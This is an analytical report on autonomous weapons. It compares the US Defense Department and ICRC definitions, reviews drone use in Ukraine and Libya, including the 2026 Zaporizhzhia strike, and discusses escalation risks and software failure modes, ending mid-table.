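# Can autonomous weapons be used without uncontrollable escalation or social unrest?

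## What autonomous weapons are and what losing control of them would mean

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Established examples include guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, drones that circle until their sensors detect an enemy radar and, on some definitions, landmines. Armed forces have mostly used such weapons in narrow settings. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, reports that the targets are usually missiles, radars or warships, civilians are mostly absent, and a person nearly always watches in real time and can step in. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries bring artificial intelligence into targeting, develop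 swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with one another) and widen the range of targets.

Critics fear that autonomous weapons will start or widen wars faster than people can stop them, and that they will make repression, coups and terrorism easier. Defenders reply that the weapons protect soldiers, keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, and can strike more precisely. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members proceed by consensus, and have spent much of that time on how to define them.

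### Two definitions and the gap between them

The US armed forces follow the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in 2026. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC's definition is almost identical but refers to "human intervention" instead of intervention by an operator. An earlier US text said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been removed. The omission doesn't change the meaning, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

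The Department of Defense and the ICRC differ mainly in how they separate autonomous weapons from other weapons. The Department of Defense goes by what the operator selected, so a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a model of tank does not qualify. The ICRC goes by what triggers the strike. An autonomous weapon's sensors compare the surroundings with a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, and a match triggers the attack. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

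*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security commentary, describes a case on which the two tests differ. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The operator selected a specific group, so the mission began as semi-autonomous. The directive leaves open whether that selection still applies if the drones hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The ICRC's test seems to give a clearer answer, that the drones are autonomous once they search for anything resembling a tank, because they are then selecting targets by matching a profile.

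Inside the Pentagon, labeling a weapon autonomous helps determine whether it needs approval from senior officials. The label matters more in the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The ICRC holds that every strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that began when a person switched the weapon on. The commander must therefore judge, when the weapon is switched on, whether every strike it might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins, as the ICRC acknowledges. But on the ICRC's reading, using a weapon with a large area, a long running time and a broad target profile soon requires more foresight than any commander has.

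Some governments and scholars define autonomous weapons much more narrowly than the US or the ICRC. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the US and ICRC wording the "standard" view and contrast it with "demanding" ones. Their example is a British definition of 2017, since superseded, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, Britain could declare that it had no autonomous weapons and intended to build none. Lundgren and Wood also think the standard view is too broad, since taken literally it covers a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. Yet they base their own definition on it, because the demanding ones tend to settle the argument in advance. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it can rewrite its own rules, nobody could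 test it properly, so it would be unlawful by definition.

The broad definition is more useful for questions of escalation and unrest because a crude weapon that fires without human supervision can start a crisis as easily as a sophisticated one. The person's role in the attack matters more than how advanced the weapon is.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a brigade sends an armed drone to destroy a rocket launcher somewhere in a wooded valley. The attack has six steps. The drone searches the valley, flying a pattern with its camera on. It detects a warm object the size of a vehicle. Software classifies the object by comparing it with stored examples, and labels it a launcher rather than a timber lorry. The object is then selected as the target. The drone fires at it or dives into it. Finally, a person or a machine assesses the result and decides whether a second attack is necessary.

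With a human in the loop, software may search for, detect and classify objects, but a person selects the target and approves the shot. A drone may then steer itself over the last few hundred metres to the target. A person usually looks at the footage afterwards.

With a human on the loop, the drone can carry out all six steps while a person watches a screen and can call off the attack. This reverses what happens when the person does nothing. In the first arrangement, the launcher survives if the operator is distracted or loses the radio link before approving the shot. In the second, the attack goes ahead unless the designers have made the drone break off when it loses contact.

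If no person is involved after launch (usually called "human out of the loop"), people must make all the judgments beforehand, including the choice of area, time and target profile. For this reason, the ICRC objects to saying that weapons make a "decision". A person always makes the decision to launch and is responsible for it.

The "loop" vocabulary comes from academic and public debate, and it fits official policy badly. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis from before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the Pentagon's policy neither mentioned nor required a "human in the loop". Just Security matches the phrase roughly to the semi-autonomous category. The match is inexact because an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a tank formation once and release a munition that makes several attacks,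 without approving each one. Supervised weapons are also classified inconsistently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, contrasts them with autonomous weapons, whereas the directive counts them as one kind of autonomous weapon. The distinction is somewhat urgent because, as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported in June 2026, revised US targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

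### Where familiar weapons fall

The table places five kinds of weapon and software by what the person does and by how the two definitions treat them.

| | What the person does | Department of Defense | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Chooses where and when to lay it | Outside the directive | Autonomous, though "unsophisticated" |
| Ship's missile defence | Switches it on, watches, can cancel | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
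| Loitering munition (a drone that circles, then dives on a target) | Depends on model and settings | Depends on who selects the target | Autonomous in some cases |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Selects the target; software steers the last stretch | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Target-recommending program | Decides whether to attack | Outside, unless part of a weapon | Outside, as decision support |

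Mines show that an autonomous weapon needs little intelligence. A mine detects, classifies and selects its target by the pressure of a footstep alone, and nobody can then stop the explosion. The ICRC notes that armed forces used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, with results bad enough to lead to special treaties. A ship's defensive gun is much more complex, but it fires at fast incoming objects, usually where there are no civilians, and a crew member supervises it.

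Loitering munitions cover most of the scale. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy could find and attack radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, which arguably made it autonomous by the Pentagon's current definition. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target after losing the link, but a pilot flew them until the final dive. The Altius is harder to place because its maker, the US company Anduril, has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", while Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A change of orders or software could thus move the same aircraft from one category to another, and an opponent watching it approach could not tell which setting was on.

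The target-recommending program is at the other end of the range because it never fires anything. That doesn't necessarily mean the person who approves its proposals adds much judgment, since that depends on how much time and information the person has.

### Losing control, and three ways a conflict can grow

The people responsible for an autonomous weapon lose control of it when they cannot predict, limit or stop its attacks in time. A supervisor who has an abort button but only two seconds' warning has too little time to exercise control. Those responsible can also lose control earlier, if they cannot predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC worries about software whose functioning changes after activation, and about swarms whose collective behaviour no one can work out from the individual drones. It thinks such weapons would probably be unlawful from the outset.

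The Department of Defense uses the narrower term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, decoys and situations nobody anticipated. Its directive aims to reduce such attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so it treats control as a matter of degree. That is sensible for a single weapon, but it overlooks the possibility that an exchange may grow into a war neither government wanted even if every weapon on both sides hits what its commander meant it to hit.

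Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when leaders intend it. For example, a government losing a border war might order its drones to strike power stations deep in enemy territory, knowing that this will widen the war and hoping that the other side will give in.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the other side takes it more seriously than intended. Suppose a navy sends autonomous drones to destroy coastal radars so that a convoy can pass, but the radars turn out to also warn the enemy of nuclear attack. The enemy's generals conclude that a strike on their missiles is coming and put them on alert.

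In accidental escalation, nobody in authority ordered the act that caused it. For example, an armed drone boat patrolling near a disputed island might mistake a coastguard launch for an attack craft and sink it.

Autonomous weapons make it harder to say what counts as that last case. Nobody ordered the boat to sink the launch, but an admiral ordered the patrol and approved the target profile, and on the ICRC's reading the attack began with the boat's activation. The government that lost the launch has even less information. It sees the wreckage and has to guess whether the cause was a malfunction, a rogue commander or a policy, and it may mistake a true claim of accident for an excuse.

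### What "unrest" can mean

"Social unrest" covers four different things. The first is repression, where a state uses the weapons against its own people, for instance to break up protests or patrol a rebellious province. The second is the seizure of power, where a small group uses them to take over a government or stay in office unlawfully, needing the consent of fewer soldiers to do so. The third is attacks by armed groups, such as insurgents, terrorists or criminal gangs, that buy, steal or build the weapons. The fourth is public opposition to the weapons themselves, through campaigns, strikes or refusals by companies and their staff. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a pre-emptive ban. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over, among other things, the use of its model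 Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

Opposition of this kind is ordinary politics and may even help keep the weapons within limits. It would be odd to count it as serious a harm as a massacre of protesters.

Repression and coups also differ from escalation in that they can happen even when the weapons work perfectly and obey every order. The danger then comes from the people who control them. An abort button does not protect a crowd if the person holding it gave the order to fire. The legal debate offers limited help because most of it concerns armed conflict, and the ICRC's 2026 analysis expressly excludes police use and the spread of the weapons.

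### Four claims to test

The statement that autonomous weapons can be used without uncontrollable escalation or social unrest combines at least four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

Commanders can keep individual weapons within limits. Trials and combat records provide direct evidence of how often weapons strike outside the area, period or type of target that their users set, and whether supervisors can stop them when they do.

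Good results for single weapons do not show that people can halt opposing autonomous forces once these begin to react to each other, because no army can test its drones against the enemy's real software before a war. The most extreme fear is a "flash war", a hypothetical conflict in which automated forces respond to one another faster than people can intervene.

Avoiding uncontrollable escalation depends partly on whether leaders fight more readily when they can send machines in place of soldiers. They might do so even with perfect control over the weapons they launch, and reliable engineering could make the problem worse by making an attack seem less risky.

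Technical safeguards may hinder thieves, but they do much less to stop a lawful owner with bad intentions. Evidence that governments, plotters and armed groups will not turn autonomous weapons on populations therefore has to come from institutions, the record of earlier weapons, and who can get hold of the new ones.

The word "can" also makes the question easier than it looks, because one controllable use is enough for a yes. Hardly anyone disputes that some uses are controllable, such as a supervised gun on a warship in an empty stretch of sea. It is harder to say whether armed forces will stay within such limits when an enemy is jamming their radio links and loosening the limits might give them an advantage.

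## What armed forces gain, and what recent wars show

### Attacks that survive jamming

Jamming gives armed forces their most immediate reason to hand more of an attack over to software. Ukraine relies heavily on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video sent by radio. A jammer drowns out that link with powerful noise on the same frequencies, and the pilot loses the drone, often during the final approach.

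Kateryna Bondar's report for the think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes Russian units that protect valuable equipment with portable jammers covering a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger stations that jam signals over much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block drones' signals, and Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

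Terminal guidance now works from far enough away that the pilot can hand control to software before the drone enters the area covered by portable jammers. In combat, the software can now recognise a target and lock on to it from about a kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres.

With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot enters a PIN, flies the drone towards the front and monitors the signal-to-noise ratio. If jamming is heavy, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through it. The pilot then finds the target on the screen and locks on to it, and the drone dives without further commands. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course slightly towards thinner armour.

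The software also removes a delay. A pilot's picture can arrive two or three seconds late, and a lorry moving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

A fully autonomous drone needs no radio link to a pilot. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reported that Ukrainian forces recovered a Russian Molniya attack drone that carried a camera and a computer but no antenna. Such a drone has no link to jam, and most Ukrainian drone detectors would miss it because they work by picking up control signals. Drones with only terminal guidance can still be detected this way, since a pilot has to be in radio contact until the lock-on. Avoiding detection is probably the strongest military argument for taking the person out of the attack entirely.

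### What the hit rates measure

CSIS also gives figures for how much the software helps. The last column of the table is one divided by the success rate.

| Who or what steers | Missions that succeed | Drones needed per success |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, most missions with small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Pilot until lock-on, then software | about 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

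Elsewhere Bondar puts the rate without the software at 10 to 20 per cent and describes the improvement as three to four times. That multiple fits only the top of her range, since a rise from 10 to 70 per cent would be sevenfold. The improvement over a highly skilled pilot is only 1.4 to 2.7 times, so much of the software's benefit comes from supplying skill that most pilots lack. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, which is a large benefit for an army short of trained people.

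These numbers are much less reliable than they look. They rest on what officers, operators and manufacturers told Bondar, and some of those manufacturers sell the modules. Nobody compared guided and unguided drones against the same targets under the same jamming. The numbers also depend heavily on what counts as a mission. If a manufacturer counts only the drones that got far enough to lock on, it leaves out those that crashed or lost their way earlier, which makes the software look better than it is. Units with the new modules may also have better pilots or easier targets.

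Bondar also reports that guided drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. That is roughly what the hit rates imply, so it looks like the same claim in another form rather than further evidence.

"Success" is also defined fairly loosely. Operators speak of a "reasonable" radius, meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but perhaps not at its weakest point. A large improvement is still plausible, because the mechanism is clear and Ukraine is paying for it. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

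The figures also come from drones that are not autonomous weapons by either definition, since on Bondar's account the operator confirms the target before the software takes over. A drone that picks its own target would help only where the pilot never gets a usable picture, where radio silence matters, or where there are more drones than pilots. Bondar's hit rates don't cover those situations or show how often such a drone would hit the right target.

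A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard made the same distinction in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The programmer described what exists as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance, and said it was not yet at "full independent 'killer robot' level".

### Fewer soldiers exposed, and faster defences

Ukraine wants to keep its soldiers out of direct combat as much as possible because Russia has many more troops. In December 2024 it attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered all the machines by remote control, so the attack is good evidence of what uncrewed weapons can do but hardly any evidence about autonomous ones.

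Autonomy would protect soldiers further, mainly by reducing the number of drone pilots, who risk detection and counterattack. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, wants soldiers only to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would then fly there, drop a bomb and return in radio silence. When Bondar wrote, the company was mass-producing its guidance module, which costs $50 to $100, but was still testing automatic targeting and bomb release. Some defenders of autonomous weapons also argue that losing machines escalates a crisis less than losing crews, but that depends on how leaders react.

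Air defence makes a better case for automatic fire, because people may be too slow. UNIAN's *Плохой знак* describes a new Russian strike drone that flies at 260 km/h and reaches 300 km/h in bursts. At the higher speed it crosses a kilometre in 12 seconds. In that time a gun crew has to notice the drone, check that it isn't friendly, aim and fire. Several drones may also arrive together. Warships have carried automatic guns for decades for this reason. The Fourth Law hopes to give infantry similar protection with sentry drones that would watch the sky in front of a trench and launch themselves at incoming FPV drones.

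Armed forces can save some time while still leaving the decision to fire to a person. Ukrainians report missiles and drones through a phone app called ePPO, and software estimates each threat's likely path. According to a deputy defence minister, the data appears on a map used by air defence officers within two to seven seconds. That helps a great deal against a missile still many kilometres away, but much less against a drone 12 seconds from a trench.

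### Arkin's argument that machines could spare civilians

The simpler of the two versions of the humanitarian argument for autonomy is that a more accurate weapon kills fewer bystanders. But accuracy only means that the weapon hits what it aims at. The Ukrainian firm ZIR says its guidance software is precise to roughly 90 cm, and a drone with that precision could still hit an ambulance if it selected one as its target.

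Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, goes further and argues that soldiers often break the law of war for reasons that machines don't share. They shoot too early because they fear for their lives, they take revenge when friends have been killed, and under stress they misread new information to fit what they already expect. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until the target is confirmed, even if that means losing the robot. It feels no anger, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person under fire. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record what they do, which might discourage abuses.

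For Arkin's argument to hold, robots only have to behave better than the people they replace. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out this view in a 2013 report that Rešlová reprints for law students in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Heyns remarked that human conduct "is not always a very high standard". He also noted that if robots could follow the law better than people, armed forces might be obliged to use them.

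Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" to make robots follow the law. It checks each attack that the planning software proposes before the weapon can fire. Programmers write the law of war and the mission's orders as constraints. Some forbid force, for instance against a hospital, and others call for it, for instance against enemy artillery in a given valley. The governor allows a shot only if an order calls for it and no rule forbids it. It also estimates the damage to the surroundings, looks for the weapon and aim point that would do the least, and blocks the shot if the expected civilian harm is too great for the military gain.

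Critics object that software can't judge context, and surrender is the hardest example. A rule against firing at anyone who has surrendered is easy to write, but the governor needs other software to identify who has surrendered. A soldier with his hands up may still have a rifle on his back. A man crawling towards a trench may be attacking it, or he may be wounded and looking for help. People work this out from what happened a minute ago, what the others in the group are doing and what they would do themselves in that position. If the classifier labels the wounded man as an attacker, the governor will apply its rules to that label and let the weapon fire. Weighing civilian harm against military gain is difficult for the same reason, because the value of destroying a bridge depends on the plan for the whole battle.

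Arkin's defenders can answer that a human pilot watching a grainy video also gets this wrong, and that a machine can hold fire whenever the target's identity is uncertain. The second point is stronger, but on a real battlefield the identity will often be uncertain. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition works well in controlled settings but loses precision in fog, at night, in towns and among decoys such as inflatable tanks. A weapon that held fire in all those conditions would spare many people but wouldn't be much use. Commanders would therefore be tempted to let it fire with less certainty, and Arkin's argument works only if they don't.

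It also assumes that they want to obey the law. The ZIR software can recognise infantry, tanks and artillery. It can also recognise civilian cars and minivans, which its users could then avoid or attack. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion piece published by Help Net Security, accepts most of the claimed benefits but concludes that the gravest danger is governments deliberately aiming these weapons at civilians. An ethical governor would not prevent such attacks if the government wrote rules that allowed them.

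One remedy is to use autonomous weapons only against objects, not people, as the ICRC proposed in 2021. That would avoid most of the surrender problem, though a tank's crew can also surrender. It would also mean giving up much of Arkin's hope that robots would treat people better than soldiers do.

### Libya in 2020

In March 2020 forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli with Turkish help and drove back Khalifa Haftar's army. A year later, in a passage that Rešlová reprints, a UN panel of experts reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target. The panel said these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

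Many newspapers took this to mean that robots had killed people on their own for the first time. The physical evidence is thin. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentions the remnants of one Kargu-2, which prove that the weapon reached Libya but not that it flew autonomously, since a pilot can also fly it by hand. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who studies drones, told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". He still thought the panel's wording heavily implied autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and pointed out that missiles and howitzers were also used in the battle, which made it hard to attribute a casualty to any one weapon.

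The headlines went further than the panel did in two places. The panel wrote "or", so only the piloted aircraft may have hit anyone. The Verge reported "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces, but the panel used that phrase for his Russian-made Pantsir air defence systems. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel never says for certain that such a weapon killed a person. An autonomous attack may well have happened in Libya, but nobody has shown that it did.

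### The V2U, and a test by Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is better because investigators have been able to take the machines apart. The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, has been in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence dismantled one that June and found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists other parts, including a Sony sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and an Intel wireless adapter. The V2U navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored photographs of the terrain, so it depends less on GPS.

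A teardown of this kind shows what a drone could do, but not what a particular V2U did in flight. Because of the wireless adapter, the drones may not always have been out of contact. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, believes that Russia uses the V2U to train its targeting software. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* also reports his view that both countries are in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat. He knows the hardware well, but he is inferring the purpose of the V2U flights.

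Almost all the evidence for Ukraine's best-known test of autonomous weapons comes from one man. In 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024, programmed to destroy whatever they found. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), they reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. If the story is true, these are probably the first known cases of an autonomous weapon killing people whom no human had selected as targets.

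"Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The drones had nothing like an ethical governor, and soldiers in the area had no way to surrender. The drones also sent back no video and had no other link, so the evidence for the two deaths must have come from somewhere else. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and was speaking at a press event. Another Small Wars Journal (2026) article adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially has no weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

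### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published its investigation of the strike in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told the newspaper that software had chosen the final target.

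They had several reasons. The fatal drone, a Molniya, flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. It also contained unencrypted Jetson Orin computers, so the experts could examine the code and the terrain pictures used for navigation. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. They concluded that people had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software had then picked an aim point there, probably the propane tanks.

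Some of this has outside support. The reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. On 1 July, five days before the strike, Beskrestnov had announced the discovery of a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, as UNIAN reported at the time, so he didn't invent the theory to explain the deaths. However, Mediafax identifies the computer in a recovered Molniya as a FlyCore FC-202 board, which is not an Nvidia module. Russia may be testing more than one version, or someone may have misidentified a part.

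Meduza notes, however, that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. According to Tom's Hardware, that drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It never reached its target, so the investigators inferred the target from the software and the flight path. A drone with no antenna and no transmissions is very hard to fly by hand, so the case against a remote pilot is strong. It is less certain that the drone was heading for the propane tanks in particular.

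Even if every detail is right, the two definitions of an autonomous weapon may classify the drone differently. A person selected the petrol station. If the station was the target, the Pentagon could call the drone semi-autonomous, because its software only chose where to strike the station. If the tank was the target, no person selected it. The drone was autonomous under the ICRC's definition either way, because a match between its camera image and a stored profile would have triggered the attack.

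Bondar told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. But according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, she has also written that the Russian technology isn't fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. Both statements can be true because people still plan the mission and choose the area.

Somebody aimed a Molniya drone carrying explosives at a petrol station in a city, and it flew into a building. The evidence doesn't quite support headlines suggesting that a machine decided to kill three civilians. A piloted drone might have hit the same wall, but nobody could correct the Molniya's course or call it off because it couldn't receive commands. Under the usual definition, the people responsible for it lost control when it took off.

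Ukraine has also continued its tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said its forces had tried out a system that picks its own targets, using it against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks.

### Whether better attacks mean less harm

Even if each autonomous attack harms fewer civilians than the attack it replaces, as optimists expect, total civilian harm could still rise. The software makes attacks cheaper, so armed forces may launch more of them.

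Bondar's figures allow a rough calculation. Take a brigade with 90 drones. At a success rate of 12 per cent, they produce about 11 successful strikes. At 75 per cent they produce about 68. If one successful strike in twenty kills a civilian, the first batch kills a civilian about half the time, and the second kills three or four. To keep civilian deaths level, the brigade would have to bring the rate down from one strike in twenty to about one in 125. (The one in twenty is an invented number, but the sixfold increase in strikes follows from the hit rates.)

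If the number of targets is fixed, however, guidance reduces the number of explosives used. A brigade that wants to destroy ten vehicles needs about 83 unguided drones or 13 guided ones. Many of the 70 additional unguided drones would miss and land elsewhere. The reduction may be greater if guided drones replace artillery shells, which are much less precise.

A shortage of either drones or targets can limit how many attacks an army carries out. In Ukraine the limit seems to be drones. The country built nearly two million in 2024 and nearly five million in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, and an army short of targets would have had little reason to increase production that much. Cheap guidance also lets soldiers with a day's training carry out attacks that used to require a skilled pilot. Software that recommends targets, as in Gaza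 and Iran, can remove the limit on targets by supplying more of them.

Vision of Humanity also reports that drone strikes worldwide rose more than a hundredfold, from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025. This is limited evidence against autonomy, because people piloted most of those drones or chose their targets, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began midway through the period. The figures also count strikes, not deaths. But they show that armed forces with cheap drones carry out a very large number of attacks, and harm per attack would have to fall by a huge amount to offset the increase.

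Nobody has measured whether autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths. That would require comparing civilian deaths per attack between autonomous and piloted drones, in similar places and against similar targets. The only case with named civilian victims is Zaporizhzhia, and a rate can't be calculated from a single case. There is some evidence that guidance has military benefits, but the humanitarian benefits of autonomy are still mostly a prediction.

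### Whether any of these uses escalated a war

No published account of these four cases describes escalation that leaders didn't want. Libya comes closest. The UN panel wrote that Turkish technology turned the tide in what had been a "low-intensity, low-technology conflict", but Turkey supplied those weapons to change the course of the war, so the escalation was deliberate. Most of the technology also wasn't autonomous. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire that October.

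The ICRC told governments in 2021 that autonomous weapons "increase the risk of conflict escalation" because their effects are difficult to anticipate and limit. It did not cite a case of such escalation.

In the middle of a brutal war, Russia and Ukraine have both tested weapons that select their own targets, and there is no known case of these weapons causing uncontrolled escalation. Ukraine's visible response to the drones over Zaporizhzhia has been slow and carried out by people. Tom's Hardware describes some 240 miles of netting, along with plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The slow response and the lack of a known case are evidence against the strongest fear, that any use of such weapons will quickly lead to uncontrolled escalation.

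The record of recent wars is not much evidence about anything else, partly because there have been few uses. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report from November, says that such weapons are not yet in widespread use, although analysts have noted that Russia has deployed them in Ukraine and the US has used them in attacks on Iran. Even if a hundred independent attacks passed without an incident, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 per cent per attack, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. That would be alarming for weapons that armies hope to launch by the thousand.

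An incident could also go unnoticed. In a war with thousands of drone strikes, one more explosion in the wrong place looks like the others. Kokhanovskyy's test stayed out of the news for two years.

The bigger problem is that these were the wrong conditions for testing the risk of escalation. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so a stray drone could hardly start one between them. The danger is greater in a standoff between two heavily armed countries still at peace, where a single mistaken attack could start the fighting. Autonomous weapons were not used in such a standoff in any of the four cases.

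## How a weapon attacks the wrong target and why supervisors may not stop it

The drone searching the wooded valley might destroy a timber lorry instead of a rocket launcher for several unrelated reasons. The scene may be unlike any its software was tested on. The enemy may have disguised something. A programmer may have made a mistake years earlier. Or the drone may have correctly followed the wrong instructions from its users. A supervisor's chance of catching the mistake depends a good deal on the cause.

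### Where wrong attacks come from

Software that has passed all its tests can still fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the think tank CNAS, gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the planes crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. No test had revealed the problem, even though everyone knew where the line was.

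Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, can fail in stranger ways. Scharre describes a study in which networks labelled pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A supervisor therefore can't assume a label is right because its confidence score is high.

In war, an enemy also looks for such weaknesses. It can break into a weapon's software, feed it false data, or learn how the weapon behaves and exploit that. In 2015 two hackers showed that they could take over the steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. Ukrainians have tried to fool drones by propping plastic sheets around propane tanks, which takes no hacking, only a guess about what the drone's camera is set to detect. Some failures appear only when two opposing systems meet, so neither side can find them in its own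 trials.

Even carefully written software contains ordinary programming errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even the lowest rate would leave more than 2,000 errors, though most would probably never matter.

One software error that did matter was in the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, reports that Army investigators found a timing error that made the computer track missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Technical specialists knew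 about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

A weapon can also work perfectly and still attack something its government didn't want attacked. Scharre imagines an autonomous drone patrolling a disputed area during a crisis. The drone correctly identifies an enemy radar that matches its target profile and destroys it, which may start a war between the two countries. An out-of-date target list has a similar effect, since a missile will usually hit the location it was given even if that location is no longer a valid target.

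A person watching a video feed might spot a decoy but cannot see a timing error, and won't notice that a target list is ten years old unless the screen shows the list's date.

### How much damage a failure can do

For Scharre, too, control means being able to predict what a weapon will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it. The risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm the weapon does before somebody corrects it. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one people control, but his argument is mainly about the harm a failure could do.

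He calls this harm the weapon's "damage potential". It grows with the power of the warhead, the number of civilians nearby, the speed of the attacks, the ammunition on board, the area the weapon can reach and the delay before anyone can step in. To isolate the effect of human approval, he compares four weapons, two of them hypothetical, that attack radars and could all use the same sensor and software.

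| Weapon | Who picks the radar | What a faulty classifier could do |
|---|---|---|
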